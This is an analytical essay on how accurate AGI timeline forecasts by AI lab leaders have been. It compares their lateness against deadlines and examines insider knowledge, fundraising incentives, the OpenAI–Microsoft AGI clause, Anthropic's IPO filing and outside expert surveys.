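The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, a milestone predicted to be two years away would take a little over three years, a lateness ratio of about 1.5. The scenario's later steps depend on AI speeding up AI research, so the 2025 pace is a poor predictor of their timing.

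### Too early, or wrong about direction

A forecast can fail because progress toward the event was too slow or because there was none. We can look at what happened after the deadline to tell which.

Amodei's code forecast was too early. The share of code that Claude wrote kept rising, and at Anthropic it apparently passed his threshold about a year late. By the Ledger's grading, Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong about the direction of change. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and researchers still reported a shortage in 2025. Musk's forecast is harder to classify because no scale defines "smarter than any single human", though AI's scores rose on nearly every test after his deadline.

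| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | 11 months | 10 months, by OpenAI's account | 0.9 |
| Altman's agents, if agents outworking staff at Anthropic counts | 12 months | 14 months | 1.2 |
| *AI 2027*, events of 2025 | Varies | Varies | About 1.5 |
| Musk's AI smarter than any human | 22 months from March 2024 | About 33 months so far | At least 1.5 |
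| Amodei's 90 percent of code, Anthropic only | 6 months | 14 to 18 months | 2.3 to 3 |

A one-year delay gives a six-month forecast a lateness ratio of 3, but a ten-year forecast a ratio of only 1.1. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". If lab leaders' errors come in fixed amounts, such as a year, their longer forecasts will have much lower ratios than their short ones. If the errors grow in proportion to the time allowed, something forecast to take three years could take seven. Nearly all the forecasts that have come due are short, so they can't show which pattern holds.

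## Inside knowledge and incentives behind the forecasts

The forecasts whose dates have passed help little in judging the longer-range ones, so it also matters who made them. Lab leaders see evidence that nobody else has, but they benefit when people expect AGI soon.

### What insiders can see

A lab's leaders work with models months before customers get them. They know how training runs turned out and how much computing power the company has ordered. 80,000 Hours, which reviews five groups of forecasters, considers this early view of the next generation the leaders' main strength. It also considers them the most accurate group about recent progress, though too optimistic, and guesses that AI will advance more slowly than they expect, "but maybe only by a few years".

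Unreleased models and chip orders cover perhaps the next year or two, so they should improve short forecasts much more than long ones. Suppose each year's progress differs from the trend by a random amount, unrelated to the amounts in other years, and an insider already knows what the next *k* years hold. For a forecast of progress over *T* years, the typical errors then compare as

insider's error / outsider's error = √(1 − k/T)

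An insider who can see one year ahead has a forecast error 29 percent smaller than an outsider's over two years, 11 percent smaller over five and 5 percent smaller over ten. The advantage in forecasting AGI is probably smaller still, because insiders can't tell from how fast models improve how much improvement AGI requires. The advantage could be larger if a lab had found a method that would raise the rate of improvement for many years, but outsiders would have trouble telling a leader who had such a method from one who was merely optimistic.

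The short-term record is mixed. OpenAI did well on two forecasts it made about a year ahead, at least on a generous reading. But Amodei was wrong about how much code AI would write within six months, even at his own company, where inside knowledge should have helped him most. Participants in Epoch AI's survey came close on several benchmarks a year ahead with only public information, but their questions were easier, so this doesn't prove that inside knowledge is useless.

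METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence that inside data are useful. METR found a sustained acceleration there that public models' scores alone had left in doubt. But insiders can also be slow to notice acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged in an updated offering document that it had not always immediately noticed a significant acceleration in its own model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

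Sarma and colleagues report that even people who share a background, an employer and a set of data often disagree widely about when AGI will come. This suggests that the labs' internal data do not settle the matter.

### Who gains from an early date

A company that seems close to AGI can ask investors for more money, offer recruits a part in something historic, and more easily get officials to listen to its views on regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves builds these incentives into a theory of "deep hype". Deep hype is a promise to transform civilization at some undefined time. Because nobody can check the promise, investors' interest can last for many years, whereas ordinary product hype fades when people try the product. He argues that shifting AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. Saying AGI is near gives governments a reason to support investment and stay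 out of the way, and repeatedly moving the date back means nobody has to answer for missing it.

Some forecasts have come shortly before funding rounds, as one would expect if fundraising influenced them. In January 2025 Altman said AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, and in April OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up. But a company that raises money almost every year will always have made some forecast shortly before a round. A better test would compare the dates an executive gives just before raising money with the dates the same person gives at other times. Belsunces Gonçalves lists forecasts from 2011 to June 2025 but doesn't compare their timing with that of the funding rounds.

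Comparing companies is another rough test of whether the need to raise money shortens forecasts. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, can fund its research from other businesses' profits, so Hassabis has less need than Amodei to impress outside investors. In January 2026 Hassabis forecast five to ten years, and a few weeks later Amodei gave a 50% chance of one to two years, or perhaps one to three. The difference fits the theory, but the two men were describing different systems, and Hassabis shortened his forecast to two to three years in October, after he had left daily management of the lab.

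Critics on online forums make a simpler argument from Elon Musk's record at Tesla. They point out that almost every year from 2015 to 2025, he said fully self-driving cars were about a year away. They suspect other technology executives of the same habit, and some have objected that Amodei's forecasts also stay a constant distance away. Musk's forecasts of AI that surpasses all of humanity fit this pattern, but Legg has kept to about 2028 for well over a decade, so not all lab founders keep postponing their dates.

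Sincere forecasts from lab founders can also skew early, because someone who expects AGI in 2070 has little reason to found a company to build it now. Suppose 1,000 researchers have honest central estimates spread evenly over the years 2028 to 2067, and only those who expect AGI before 2033 start labs. The 125 founders would have an average estimate of 2030, while the average for all 1,000 researchers would be between 2047 and 2048. The founders' average would be the same regardless of when AGI actually arrived.

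This bias is harder to correct than salesmanship because sincere forecasters can have it too. Legg expected human-level AI in the 2020s before DeepMind existed, so he can't have invented the date to sell the company. But someone with that view was also unusually likely to start an AI lab.

### How good are the replies?

Defenders of the labs answer that talk of dangerous AI can cost a company money. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic warned investors its positions on safety and regulation could bring "political backlash". The US Defense Department had already barred the company as a supplier after it refused to lift restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its technology. That dispute was about military use, not about when powerful AI will arrive, so it shows only that a company's safety positions can cost it money.

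Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If fear sold shares, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasize the danger there. Risks do take up nearly a third of the filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks.

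Some leaders have also moved their dates later, which is surprising if their forecasts are meant to raise money. Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that a receding date is part of deep hype. A theory that predicts both early and later dates is hard to refute, but a revision that makes a forecast less urgent when no deadline is near would count against it. Repeating "five years" each year avoids a deadline without losing any urgency, but Hassabis gave up some urgency in early 2025 when he went from "three to five years" to "five to ten" within two months, with no deadline near. Zuckerberg similarly admitted in July 2026, while Meta was spending heavily on AI, that agents had progressed more slowly than he expected.

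According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said he also used urgent language because he wanted governments, economists and the public to take the approaching technology more seriously. This motive has nothing to do with sales and may be admirable, but like a sales motive, it gives him a reason to stress the early end of whatever range he believes.

### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's largest partner, Microsoft, also had a financial stake in how the term AGI was applied. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost of computing. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the arrangement later gave OpenAI's board alone the power to declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft could then keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, and it could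 not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI by itself.

The Charter's definition is too vague to decide a contract dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2023 agreement between the companies, reported by The Information in December 2024, that defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test doesn't measure whether a system matches human abilities. Alphabet earned about that much in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. A lab could also build a system that outperforms people at most work and never make $100 billion from it, if competitors with similar systems drove down the price.

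The power to declare AGI gave OpenAI leverage, and Microsoft reportedly worried that its partner would use it too early, according to Fortune (2025). The companies revised the terms on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced its March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI (2025) said that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration. A verified declaration would have had these effects:

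| Right or payment | What the October 2025 terms provided |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of models and products | Continues through 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Ends when the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that comes first |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | End with AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Ends when the panel verifies AGI |

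The last row gave the two companies opposite interests in the date. The revenue share was 20 percent. If OpenAI sold $50 billion worth of products a year, to use an invented figure, each year by which AGI came earlier would have saved it $10 billion. The panel removed OpenAI's power to collect that money on its own word, but OpenAI still had a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one. (Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI would have returned part of the saving to it.)

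In April 2026 the companies removed the condition. OpenAI now pays the revenue share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032 that is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Quartz (2026) concludes that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what the two companies owe each other. A person familiar with Microsoft's position described the deal to The Irish Times as giving up "exclusivity in return for certainty" (*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026). Malik (2026) wrote in late July that the companies had revised the partnership again, but the change in the headline, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, was already part of the April agreement.

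So when Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, nothing in the Microsoft contract depended on it any longer. A year earlier, such a remark from OpenAI's president could have alarmed Microsoft. The end of the clause may have made OpenAI's executives freer to say it. But Astra was also much better than any model OpenAI had in 2025, so the timing alone can't show that the contract had been holding them back.

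### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's share offering creates a different kind of financial incentive for optimistic forecasts. On 10 November 2026 the company set terms under which it and existing shareholders would sell up to $64.4 billion in shares, at a price that could value the company at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A separate sale to business partners would raise another $26 billion. Anyone who holds shares in a company valued this highly gains if investors expect rapid progress. Outside shareholders couldn't easily pressure the founders to be optimistic, though, because the founders' special share would carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

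The updated filing contains an undated forecast about AI research. Anthropic said it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", UA.News reports. It had not found that any current model crossed the threshold. Anthropic presented such progress as a risk because models could improve faster than the company can test them and make them safe. The forecast is also a selling point. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better successors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic wanted investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that safety work could fall behind.

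"May soon" is much weaker than the "late 2026 or early 2027" that Anthropic gave the White House in March 2025. Legal risk probably explains some of the difference. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a US registration statement, and the legal protection for listed companies' forward-looking statements doesn't cover an initial public offering. An executive who gives a date on a podcast faces much less risk, so the vaguer wording doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's view has changed.

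The prospectus is more definite about AI's economic impact. Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that the cumulative impact will be $22.5 trillion through 2031, and says this is probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Spread over six years, that would be about 3 percent of world output a year. An impact of this size wouldn't require a country of geniuses in a data centre, though Anthropic's view that the estimate is too low is compatible with one.

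Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as useful evidence because it reflects informed bets by people who could lose money. Observer reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. Only 8 percent of that falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045. The commitments show that Anthropic expects strong demand for AI over a long period, but the company could reasonably make them whether it expected powerful AI in 2027 or 2035.

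### The outside panels

Forecasters with less to gain give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a median AGI date of 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of forecasting political and economic questions). Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is as likely as not is later, because the conditional probability must reach 62.5 percent for the overall probability to reach 50 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

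The 2026 survey by AI Impacts, the group behind Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers, had a median forecast of 2042. Its 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. If both surveys asked the same question, the researchers' date moved five years earlier in about three years.

The midpoint of Hassabis's latest range is April 2029, about 21 years before the Institute's median expert forecast and 13 years before the AI Impacts figure. Differing definitions explain part of each gap. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is much harder than Suleyman's office tasks, but it isn't obviously harder than Hassabis's "all the cognitive capabilities", and Amodei's definition requires Nobel-level work in most fields.

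Legg's forecasts show roughly how much a stricter definition should delay the expected date for someone who shares the labs' general outlook. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If the Institute's definition were stricter than Hassabis's by the same amount, which seems an overestimate, definitions would explain three to six years of the 21-year gap. The other 15 to 18 years would be real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

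The 13-year AI Impacts gap is harder to divide among its possible causes. "Every task" includes physical ones, so the researchers may be allowing time for robots that Hassabis's October definition doesn't require. Sarma and colleagues also report that reframing a survey question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The gap falls within that range, so it may reflect the survey's wording as much as the researchers' beliefs about AI.

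The researchers' answers have other problems. 80,000 Hours notes that in the 2023 survey the median researcher gave AI only a 10 percent chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but the survey's median date for AI that can do every task was 2047. For both to be right, the chance of automating AI research would have to rise from 10 percent to at least 50 percent in about four years. The researchers have also predicted progress too late. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and 80,000 Hours thinks it could do so by 2023 or 2024. By that estimate, it took one or two years instead of five, a lateness ratio of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with at least 2.3 for Amodei's forecast about code.

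The Forecasting Research Institute has found a similar error in its own panel, saying in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect the panel's AGI date to move earlier, but not to replace it with a lab's date. Benchmarks leave out much of what AGI requires. An expert who corrected all her mistakes about benchmarks could still say 2045 if she thought AI was decades away from being able to learn on the job or run a business.
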